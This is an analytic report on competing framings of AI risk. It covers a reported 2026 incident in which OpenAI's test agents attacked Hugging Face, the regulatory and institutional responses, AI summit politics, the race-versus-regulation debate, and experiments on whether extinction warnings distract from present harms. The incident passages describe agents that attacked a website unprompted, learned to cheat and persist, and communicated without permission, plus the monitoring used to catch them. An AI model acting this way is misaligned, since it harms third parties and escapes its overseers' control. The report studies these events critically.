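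Other members of Congress wanted binding rules or more access to information. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for judging the safety of its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a letter, Representative Casar's office raised "potential negligence" and called for hearings and federal guardrails. In its reply, OpenAI pointed mainly to already public reports and presentations.

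The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, is examining whether AI companies have treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the FTC took its first steps before OpenAI's disclosure in July. The break-in therefore did not start the inquiry, though the inquiry may well cover it. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that as of 1 October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

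Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, treats AI as a tool. He argues that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. This framing keeps responsibility with people, but it fits the incident badly because nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* discusses strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody proves the company was careless. Courts would first have to decide whether an agent is a product, and what counts as a defect in a system designed to act on its own.

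Rules that apply only at release would have missed this case, because the testing itself caused the damage. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models, according to TheWrap. But OpenAI was able to stop its tests. It didn't begin doing so until 19 July because it hadn't known earlier that it needed to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has written safety rules. By the end of September, the White House had obtained only a voluntary pledge from the companies.

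### Weeks of missed signs

A lecturer at the National Law School of India University was struck by how little the people in charge had understood. *AI’s real danger is not the future*, the lecturer's opinion article in The Indian Express, says that humans "failed to notice what was happening for weeks". This is slightly unfair, since an OpenAI team did notice a strange event in late May. The failure came afterwards, in understanding the event and telling the right people.

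Security specialists reached a similar view in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

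Under this framing, people did not understand the systems they were running because knowledge stayed within one team and nobody had clear enough rules for raising the alarm, so managers at AI companies must act. OpenAI is clarifying when staff should report a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

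These writers describe people who lacked information. None of the writers claims that using AI had weakened the engineers' judgement, so they apply the cognitive framing only loosely.

The remedy may raise the stricter question later. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 24 working days to review them, so OpenAI has little choice but to let machines do most of the monitoring. It eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. This cognitive offloading would have helped in July, but it could also leave engineers less prepared for whatever the monitors miss, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general.

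### Science fiction and modern values

Hardly anyone seems to have described the break-in as a change in how people make or pass on culture. The closest accounts are about stories. The Czech weekly Respekt observed in *Kdo přežije ve věku AI* (2026) that films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* influence how people think about AI risk. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls AI extinction a "made-up risk" that people fear mainly because of science fiction. Mounk, who interviews him in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, mentions the idea that models may learn to misbehave from such stories in their training data.

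OpenAI believes the agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained models to work in teams, which is a plainer explanation of that part of the behaviour. Even if Kaplan is right about where people's fears come from, a fear that came from a film can still be justified. None of these accounts includes a cultural remedy or a view on who should act.

A September essay in 444, a Hungarian news site, is more about values than culture in the narrow sense. It treats escaped AI agents as one danger alongside unemployment, concentrated power and the collapse of shared knowledge. It argues that the real problem is that modern societies cannot act together against a danger they are creating, and that people are wrong to frame AI as a technological threat.

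The essay traces this to the idea that progress means more wealth and better technology. Modern societies have no agreed values that would justify limiting either. Companies fear their share prices will collapse if they stop, and governments fear losing power to a rival. The essay therefore looks to civil society, civil disobedience and sympathetic politicians to pause AI development at its present capability.

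This framing explains much that OpenAI's report leaves out, such as why a company might hesitate to halt an important test. But it is too general to explain why these agents attacked this website in July, since the same values presumably influenced every AI company in June. OpenAI also paused some training after the incident without waiting for its competitors, which suggests that a company can slow down on its own for a while. The essay concedes that there may not be enough time to organise a broad movement.

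### Power without understanding

The Indian Express essay also applies the wisdom framing, more directly than any other commentary here. It compares AI researchers with the physicists whose equations made the atomic bomb possible, and argues that people can create powerful things long before they understand the consequences. Drawing on Plato, the lecturer says wisdom starts with recognising what one does not know and acting accordingly. The essay recommends the humanities and social sciences, which teach people to examine the assumptions behind an answer. It describes a ten-week course in which first-year law students read Plato and a novel about twentieth-century science.

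OpenAI made the kind of mistake the essay addresses, although a reading course would not have stopped the agents. After the outage in early July, it repaired the affected system and resumed the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. Someone with the authority to stop the tests needed to ask what the company still did not know. OpenAI's new rule about who may approve a restart is a small institutional version of that check.

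Other critics blame the industry's habits. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His experience makes the accusation worth taking seriously, but it is about the industry and is not evidence about the decisions of July. *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026) argues that people cannot rely on a handful of companies to prevent a catastrophe. If Walther and Coxon are right, citizens and governments have to set the pace because the companies will not.

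### Shared measures and conflicts

Independent investigation has the widest support. METR wants to find out how the behaviour arose so that developers can prevent it, while Hawley wants to know who was at fault. Anyone who distrusts the companies, or thinks insiders missed something obvious, will also want outsiders to investigate.

These purposes can conflict. Engineers who expect punishment may tell an investigator less. The FTC reportedly plans to seek testimony from METR's researchers, which could make companies more reluctant to give them access in the future. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by separating safety investigations from those that assign blame, as many countries do after air crashes.

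Pausing also appeals to people with different aims, but they disagree about when to start again. OpenAI would resume when it is satisfied with its own safeguards, while Sanders and Casar would wait for a regulator's rules. The 444 essay proposes using the pause for a wider debate about what progress is for. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, rejects the Sanders and Casar bill, arguing that China would not stop. Some European technology executives think talk of extinction will lead to the wrong remedy. One, quoted in Enikos' *AI* (2026), would rather spend the time making existing rules and standards work.

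Within the technical framing, safeguards can conflict with testing. OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards to learn what its models could do. With full safeguards, the tests would have been safer but might have revealed less. Safeguards can also hinder people who use AI to defend networks, as Ogles (2026), the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, reminded OpenAI in July.

| Framing | Cause named | Who must act | Measures favoured | What is left out |
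|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Models learned to cheat and persist, and safeguards were missing | Developers and evaluators | Retraining, isolation, monitoring, study of root causes | Competition between companies, and who should pay for the harm |
| Regulatory | A company continued a hazardous test without outside control | Congress, the FTC and courts | Inquiries, liability, access for agencies, binding rules or a ban | How to train a model that would not attack |
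| Cognitive, in a loose sense | Staff saw signs but did not understand them or tell the right people | Managers at AI companies | Clear rules for raising alarms and stopping tests | Why the agents attacked, and whether AI affects its overseers' judgement |
| Cultural | No direct account found; some commentators point to science fiction | Nobody named | None proposed | Most of the incident itself |
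| Wisdom | Power grew faster than understanding, and markets and rivalry rewarded speed | Citizens, teachers and politicians | A temporary halt, civic pressure, education in the humanities | What engineers should repair first |

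## How framings compete in governments and at summits

Governments have less freedom than the commentators on the Hugging Face break-in, who could each keep their own framing, because a minister has to write one law, fund particular research and name the office that does it. Each choice favours some descriptions of AI danger over others, and often reflects the kind of country officials want to build.

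### Visions of a good future

Such a picture is a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, defined these imaginaries in 2015 as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that people who share such a vision believe science and technology can bring about a certain kind of society, which will support science and technology in return.

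For example, one engineer's hope that every child will have an AI tutor becomes an imaginary when many people share it, a ministry commits funding that will outlast the minister, and politicians visit classrooms to be photographed with the tutor. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, traces the concept to 2009, when it was about nations and how they saw themselves. The 2015 definition does not mention nations, so a company or a movement can have an imaginary too.

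An imaginary is broader than a framing. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit than the framing of a problem, less tied to one issue and less directed at a goal. Two ministers may both imagine a country made rich by AI and still disagree about whether the main danger is a faulty model or a foreign rival.

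### Three manifestos

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the imaginaries of three groups that argue about AI, using one text for each. MIRI's *The Problem* represents people who worry most about existential risk. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the American investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as they can. A 2022 statement of research principles from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study the harm AI does now and who profits from it.

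| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | Extinction, unless the world stops in time | Abundance through growth | Technology that answers to marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI companies are not serious enough about it | Free markets, ambition and merit | Care, solidarity and shared control |
| Science and technology | AI takes over research and escapes human control | Technology can solve any material problem | Technology is political, and some of it should not exist |
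| What people can still do | Agree on a worldwide halt | Clear the way for entrepreneurs | Organise and redistribute power |
| Policies that follow | An international "off switch" | Deregulation | Community control of research, pay for participants, refusal of harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each of the three texts presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its proposed remedy. They call this determinism, which seems a little unfair to MIRI and DAIR, because warning of harm unless people act implies that they can prevent it.

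The larger weakness is that a single text represents each group. Many people who fear extinction would prefer better tests to a halt. DAIR's statement is mainly about how to do research, so it is a poor guide to the laws that critical scholars want. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their work as a snapshot, and it shows how far apart the positions can be but not how common each one is.

As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend the "sociotechnical pragmatism" of Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), whose *Competing narratives in AI ethics* rejects both the belief that only better technology can fix society and the scepticism of people who see little except unacceptable risk. A pragmatic government would record the harm AI does, test rules on a small scale and revise them, and give injured people a way to complain and win compensation. The obvious objection is MIRI's argument that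 some disasters allow no second attempt. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that most AI failures today can be observed and corrected, and that nuclear regulators also learned from accidents, but they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds.

### The critical position

Critical scholars start with people whom AI has already harmed. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) quotes two American examples. Police wrongly arrested Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Mortgage approval software discriminated against applicants of colour.

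Critical scholars look at who had the power to use the software, whereas an engineer would look for the fault in it. A company sold the facial recognition system and a police force bought it, but the people whose faces it searched had no say. A more accurate system might have spared Woodruff, but the police would still have decided whom to search for. DAIR therefore wants affected communities to help define the problem, design the research and publish the results, and wants researchers to pay them for this work. It also wants people to be able to refuse a system even when it works.

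One strength of this position is that its evidence consists of events that have already happened to identifiable people, so a court or ministry can act on it without a forecast. Another is that it addresses compensation, the gap Kaminski sees in risk regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research showing that few incidents involving AI end in compensation, and that those few usually rely on older laws, such as those on intellectual property. The position also draws attention to who benefits from a warning. If officials mainly fear a future superintelligence, the companies trying to build one become the experts officials must consult.

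The critical position is weaker against dangers that have no victims yet, because there is nobody to interview about the harm. Communities also disagree among themselves. Some residents may want a camera on their street that their neighbours oppose, and a commitment to community control does not settle who represents the street. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that some critical scholars think the harm is so deeply rooted that governing AI is futile. But they also say that this school of thought favours regulation and influenced the EU's AI Act, so futility can hardly be its general view. Some critics also claim that attention to extinction reduces concern about present harm. Testing this "distraction hypothesis" requires evidence of how audiences react, which manifestos do not provide.

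### What larger collections show

Bakiner (2023) avoids the problem of relying on three texts by analysing 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, companies, campaigners and other groups described their worries in different and often conflicting ways. They disagreed about what AI is, whether the law can or should steer technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. Many also disagreed with the lawmakers' view of AI. The responses show the range of opinion among those who submitted them, but not which responses the legislators acted on.

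In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found their narratives "strikingly similar". All four governments described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that the state must help to direct. Their cultural, political and economic plans differed more. Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a lock-in, in which governments that have invested money and made promises come under pressure to show results.

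A country's people may not share the outlook of its official national strategy. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found no single national view in any of the three countries.

Allaham and colleagues counted which dangers of AI appeared in English-language news articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. One article could count in several categories. On a sample of 300 effects, the model's labels agreed well with the researchers' own.

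| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious actors | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

The dangers closest to the technical framing, such as unsafe or unreliable systems, appeared in about a fifth of American and Israeli articles. Over-reliance on AI and loss of human agency, which are closest to the cognitive framing, appeared in 9.3 per cent of articles overall, the smallest share of any category. The newspapers covered fraud and jobs much more.

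The American articles also show how a count of topics can hide a disagreement. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles and left-wing outlets in 24.9 per cent. But the right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-wing outlets reported on the mortgages and the arrest. Economic, social and environmental harm was the only topic that right-wing outlets mentioned clearly less often than left-wing outlets did, in 25.7 per cent of articles compared with 36.7 per cent. Centre-right outlets mentioned it most often, in 40.2 per cent.

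Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they found, and missed much of the paywalled material. Their data also end before the incidents of 2026, which may well have changed the proportions.

### Summits and institutes change their names

The British government named the first global meeting on AI risk, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, delegates discussed four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected abilities in the most advanced models, loss of control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The government had chosen to limit the summit to the most advanced models.

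Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, objected to that emphasis in a speech at the US embassy in London. She asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man when he lost his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. Most of the civil society groups in London for the summit were not invited to it, and met at the British Library instead.

The guest list probably also affected which dangers delegates discussed. Many people working on AI and cybersecurity in Washington worried most about China. But the hosts had invited China, and the discussion of cyberattacks covered only criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. CSIS thought discussing attacks by states would have clashed with the effort to bring the rivals together.

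Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the name, calling their meetings the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the AI Action Summit (Paris, 2025) and the AI Impact Summit (Delhi, 2026). The speeches also changed in Paris, where JD Vance, the new American vice-president, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Observer Research Foundation's *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025) reports that the EU signalled a turn towards deregulation at the summit and announced €200 billion of investment.

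Governments did not have strict safety rules even before they changed the summits' title. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the only firm commitment in the Bletchley declaration was to meet again.

The institutes that governments set up to test AI provide a better comparison, because outsiders can examine their work. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. Most of the institute's work seems to have continued after the change. Oldenburg and Papyshev, citing its research agenda from that year, say it still covered deception by models and loss of control, and they also list bias among its topics.

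The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department kept the centre's task of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with companies, but added the new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. An institute's staff, budget, published tests and powers are better evidence of whether it has changed than its name.

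American and Chinese officials used different names for the talks they agreed to hold in September 2026. Washington called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American term refers to future systems more powerful than people, while the Chinese term covers all AI, from missiles to school tutors. Washington said both sides had accepted its term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which does not depend on what the talks are called.

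### When regulation becomes the danger

In the competition framing, AI is a contest between states or firms, and falling behind is the main danger. Safety rules, seen as protection in other framings, look like a handicap here because rivals may not have to follow them. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the White House that state laws on AI might undermine national security.

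Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up oversight now in exchange for speed, and plan to write the rules once they have won. He argues that it makes sense only if three things are true:

- a short burst of speed produces a lead that lasts
- safety rules slow developers down enough to matter
- the country that gets there first gains more security than it loses by hurrying

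Abiri is most convincing about America's lead over China. On a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On a standard test of general knowledge, the gap fell during 2024 from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri explains that ideas spread quickly because costs fall, researchers change jobs and many companies publish their models.

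These figures stop in early 2025, and a gap that closes can open again. Votes on chatbot answers also say little about military uses.

A supporter of the race could also use the figures to argue for racing. If testing rules delay an American company by two months, an eight-month lead over its Chinese rival shrinks to six months, but a one-month lead becomes a one-month deficit. Short leads make the prize smaller, as Abiri says, but they also make every delay more frightening to someone who thinks being first matters at all. So his argument depends heavily on the third assumption, that hurrying makes a country safer.

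He argues that weaker rules would make it easier to spread disinformation and mount cyberattacks in the near term, and to make biological weapons somewhat later. In the long run, each country would have a reason to deploy systems it could not control. Since dangerous abilities spread as fast as useful ones, the leading country's rivals would soon have them too. His title adapts "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War idea that neither side could win a nuclear war.

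He argues against the second assumption partly by citing environmental law, where economists have found that regulation usually has only small effects on competitiveness. But car makers had years to adapt to exhaust limits, and European businesses that lobbied to delay the AI Act would not agree that its rules cost them little.

Other writers think the lead is worth defending. Abiri cites Janet Egan and two colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, who want the United States to preserve its advantage through deliberate policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's objection to a pause, that China would not stop, also applies to Abiri's argument. He shows that everyone would be safer if nobody raced, but a government that believes its rival will race anyway has to decide what to do on its own.

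Abiri sees a similar bargain in China. President Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology, and in July 2023 regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules for generative AI. But they kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict content controls. Since Chinese officials debate in private, outsiders can't be sure that regulators dropped the requirement for fear of losing a race.

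### A voluntary accord and a call to slow down

In 2023, Dario Amodei told American senators that a pause in the United States would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide.

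Like his colleague Jared Kaplan, he had objected to stopping alone, and industry coordination and global cooperation are meant to avoid that. Anthropic committed only to using the outside evaluators, the one step it could take by itself.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety concerns.

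President Trump kept to the competition framing. By mid-September he had rejected guardrails, and later that month he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. Each is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A few days later he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

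The accord borrows its measures from risk regulation but leaves out the fines. It also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. An auditor can report that a company has followed its own procedures even if it is moving as fast as it can, so Trump could sign the accord and promise on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's proposal would limit speed only if its second and third steps followed, and those require competitors and rival governments to agree.

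### Ideas or interests

Light regulation often accompanies talk of international competition, but that does not show that the talk produced the policy. Politicians may regulate lightly because they fear losing a race. Or companies may dislike regulation for commercial reasons and mention China because that argument persuades politicians.

There is good evidence that people choose framings to suit their interests. In 2018, before chatbots were a mass product, Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing suggested that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. His company faced a different threat then, but the argument was much the same as today's. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) note that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry. They also find references to an "AI race" in the European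 Commission's 2025 plan for AI. They argue that companies now help produce the rules for their own models by presenting their preferred solutions as neutral expertise.

A scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in Inquirer's *AI's greatest risk* (2025) that governments compete to define AI risk in ways that serve their own interests. In this account, the United States talks about existential risk from advanced models because its companies make them, Europe talks about trustworthy AI because it is good at regulation, and China calls AI safety a global public good in order to challenge Western dominance. The scholar concludes that governments construct a story first and then derive the threats from it.

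That goes too far. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that would be true even if no government had a narrative about it. The description of the United States was also out of date, since by September 2025 its government talked mostly about dominance. But the change supports the scholar's broader point, because the models had not become less dangerous when the government stopped stressing the danger.

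The same framing can also accompany opposite policies. In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he also called for safeguards. His executive order had required companies to report on models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Trump cancelled the order and gave American leadership as his reason. If both presidents believed in an AI race, that belief alone cannot explain why only one of them regulated.

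Interests do not explain everything either, because people need some idea of the world before they know what their interests are. A government will pay for a lead in AI only if it thinks a lead is worth having. Neither explanation clearly fits Amodei's essay. A slower pace could cost Anthropic sales, which suggests Amodei wrote from conviction, but it could also preserve the position of companies that are already ahead.

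Oldenburg and Papyshev, who study imaginaries, write that it is unclear how these ideas reach policy makers. Christian Katzenbach, who also studies them, said in *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019), an interview published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, that the effect of national AI strategies on policy was "hard to evaluate for now". He thought the strategies probably reflected ideas already circulating.

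A better test would follow one rule from its first draft to the final law. The licensing requirement that China dropped in 2023 would be hard to trace, but the reporting threshold in Biden's order would be easier. Researchers could compare the text and dates of the drafts with those of the letters that companies and campaigners sent, and interview the officials who wrote the drafts. If officials were already using an argument before any company had lobbied for it, that would strengthen the case that ideas shaped the rule.

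## What experiments show about framings and public opinion

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern about its present harms. If it is true, warning the public about a future catastrophe weakens the case for protecting people from biased software today, even when that isn't the intent.

### The distraction hypothesis

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, published a strong version of the claim in April. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about dangers that do not exist yet, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only the makers of AI can control it. He presents this as the opposite of what American tobacco executives did in 1953, when they met and decided to answer the evidence on smoking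 by asking for more research.

Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the order of events. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules American companies had written. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

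This is weak evidence about why the law changed. The legislators who delayed the Act's high-risk rules in 2026 blamed late standards, and businesses had lobbied over the cost. The argument about motives is also partly a guess, and it does not fit everyone who gives the warning. MIRI, for example, wants governments to shut down the most advanced AI work, which would not serve the industry's interests. But companies can profit from a fear they did not invent, and a sincere warning may distract people as easily as a cynical one. Researchers do not need to know anyone's motives to test whether the warnings distract people.

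### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third included 4,800 Americans that June.

Each participant either saw no headlines or read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms, and a third only about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

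In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question combined several judgements, since a person may think that AI could cause a disaster but probably won't. So in the second experiment they asked separately how likely a harm was in the next ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third experiment used all of these questions.

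The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. An effect of +0.28 means the first group's average rating was 0.28 points higher.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
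| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before they collected the data, and in 69 tests about three p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance if no headline had any effect. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

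Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the headlines should also have lowered people's ratings of present harms. Seven of the table's ten rows cover those ratings, and the rating rose in six of them, although only one rise was clearly larger than chance would produce.

The exception is the 0.42-point fall in how significant people judged present harms would be in the second experiment. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual limit of 0.05, but it is barely weaker evidence than a value just below the limit would be. This is the study's best evidence for distraction, but the third experiment did not reproduce it. The effect there was +0.11, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which suggests that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4 points. That range allows for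 a slight distraction effect, but not one as large as the second experiment suggested. The second experiment also differed from the third in that half its participants were British and each participant rated fewer statements.

The article's title is therefore a little stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results better in the text, where they report finding no consistent evidence of distraction.

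Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. These ratings are odd if participants took the question literally, because a catastrophe for all of humanity would be worse than a biased hiring program. Some may have given a high number to anything that sounded bad.

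The groups in the experiments also read about different things, a weakness that Cacciatore and colleagues criticize. This matters less here because supporters of the distraction hypothesis are worried about which subjects the headlines cover. A bigger limitation is that people read five headlines once and answered straight away. Years of coverage, or headlines about real events such as the break-in at Hugging Face, might have different effects.

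### From concern to money and time

Ratings of concern cannot detect the kind of distraction Kayser-Bril cares about most, in which one issue takes up time that institutions would have spent on another. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten each, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between them. If the committee used to spend all ten days on discrimination and now spends six of them on superintelligence, present harms have lost more than half their time, even if every voter is as worried about them as before.

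Officials also do not simply follow the public's worries. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff compared how the American public and federal policy makers talked about AI over time, to see whether changes in one group's discussion came before changes in the other's. The public did lead policy makers' attention to AI in general, but only when it discussed the economic side of AI. It had no special role in drawing attention to ethical questions, so steady public concern about wrongful arrests may not keep the subject on the agenda.

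The events of 2023 give a mixed picture. The Bletchley summit focused on the most advanced models, but President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the largest models. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, a few months after that spring's intense coverage of extinction warnings.

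Present harms still received attention in these cases, but the cases don't show how much time and money those harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers could estimate this better by counting hearings, bills and grants on each subject over several years, and by comparing countries where warnings about extinction received more and less attention.

### Which messages people choose

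For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages on the dangers of AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. They chose the most and the least compelling of the four, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person therefore saw each message about three times.

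Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had more similar scores than those on any other theme, so their success did not depend on the wording of one message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

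The method, maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it makes people pick a worst one as well as a best. When people rate messages one at a time, they tend to rate them all highly. A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst equally often, and one message's score can rise only if others fall. So the test always ranks one message first and another last, even if all 18 are excellent or all are useless.

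For the same reason, the ranking does not measure whether any message changes anyone's mind. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 32 people in 100 to write to their representative, and one about extinction would lead 30. If most people find the first slightly more compelling, it will win by a wide margin, although the two would produce almost the same number of letters. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group that read no messages, and the ranking does not measure support for a policy before and after reading. Participants also had to predict what would move them to act, which people often do badly.

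People in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message, job loss, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on AI risk, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public. They take extinction seriously but think that most people do not respond well to hearing about it. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to things outside their own experience, but they concede that nobody has shown these psychological mechanisms at work for AI. They had reached their view before the message test, which they present as confirming it, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.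 However, as campaigners they have no obvious interest in choosing a message that fails.

They also cite Google searches. Between August 2021 and September 2025, few people searched for "AI extinction", even around the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a 16-year-old Californian who had used a chatbot. The timing suggests that this news interested people in regulation more than any open letter had, but searches could have risen then for other reasons.

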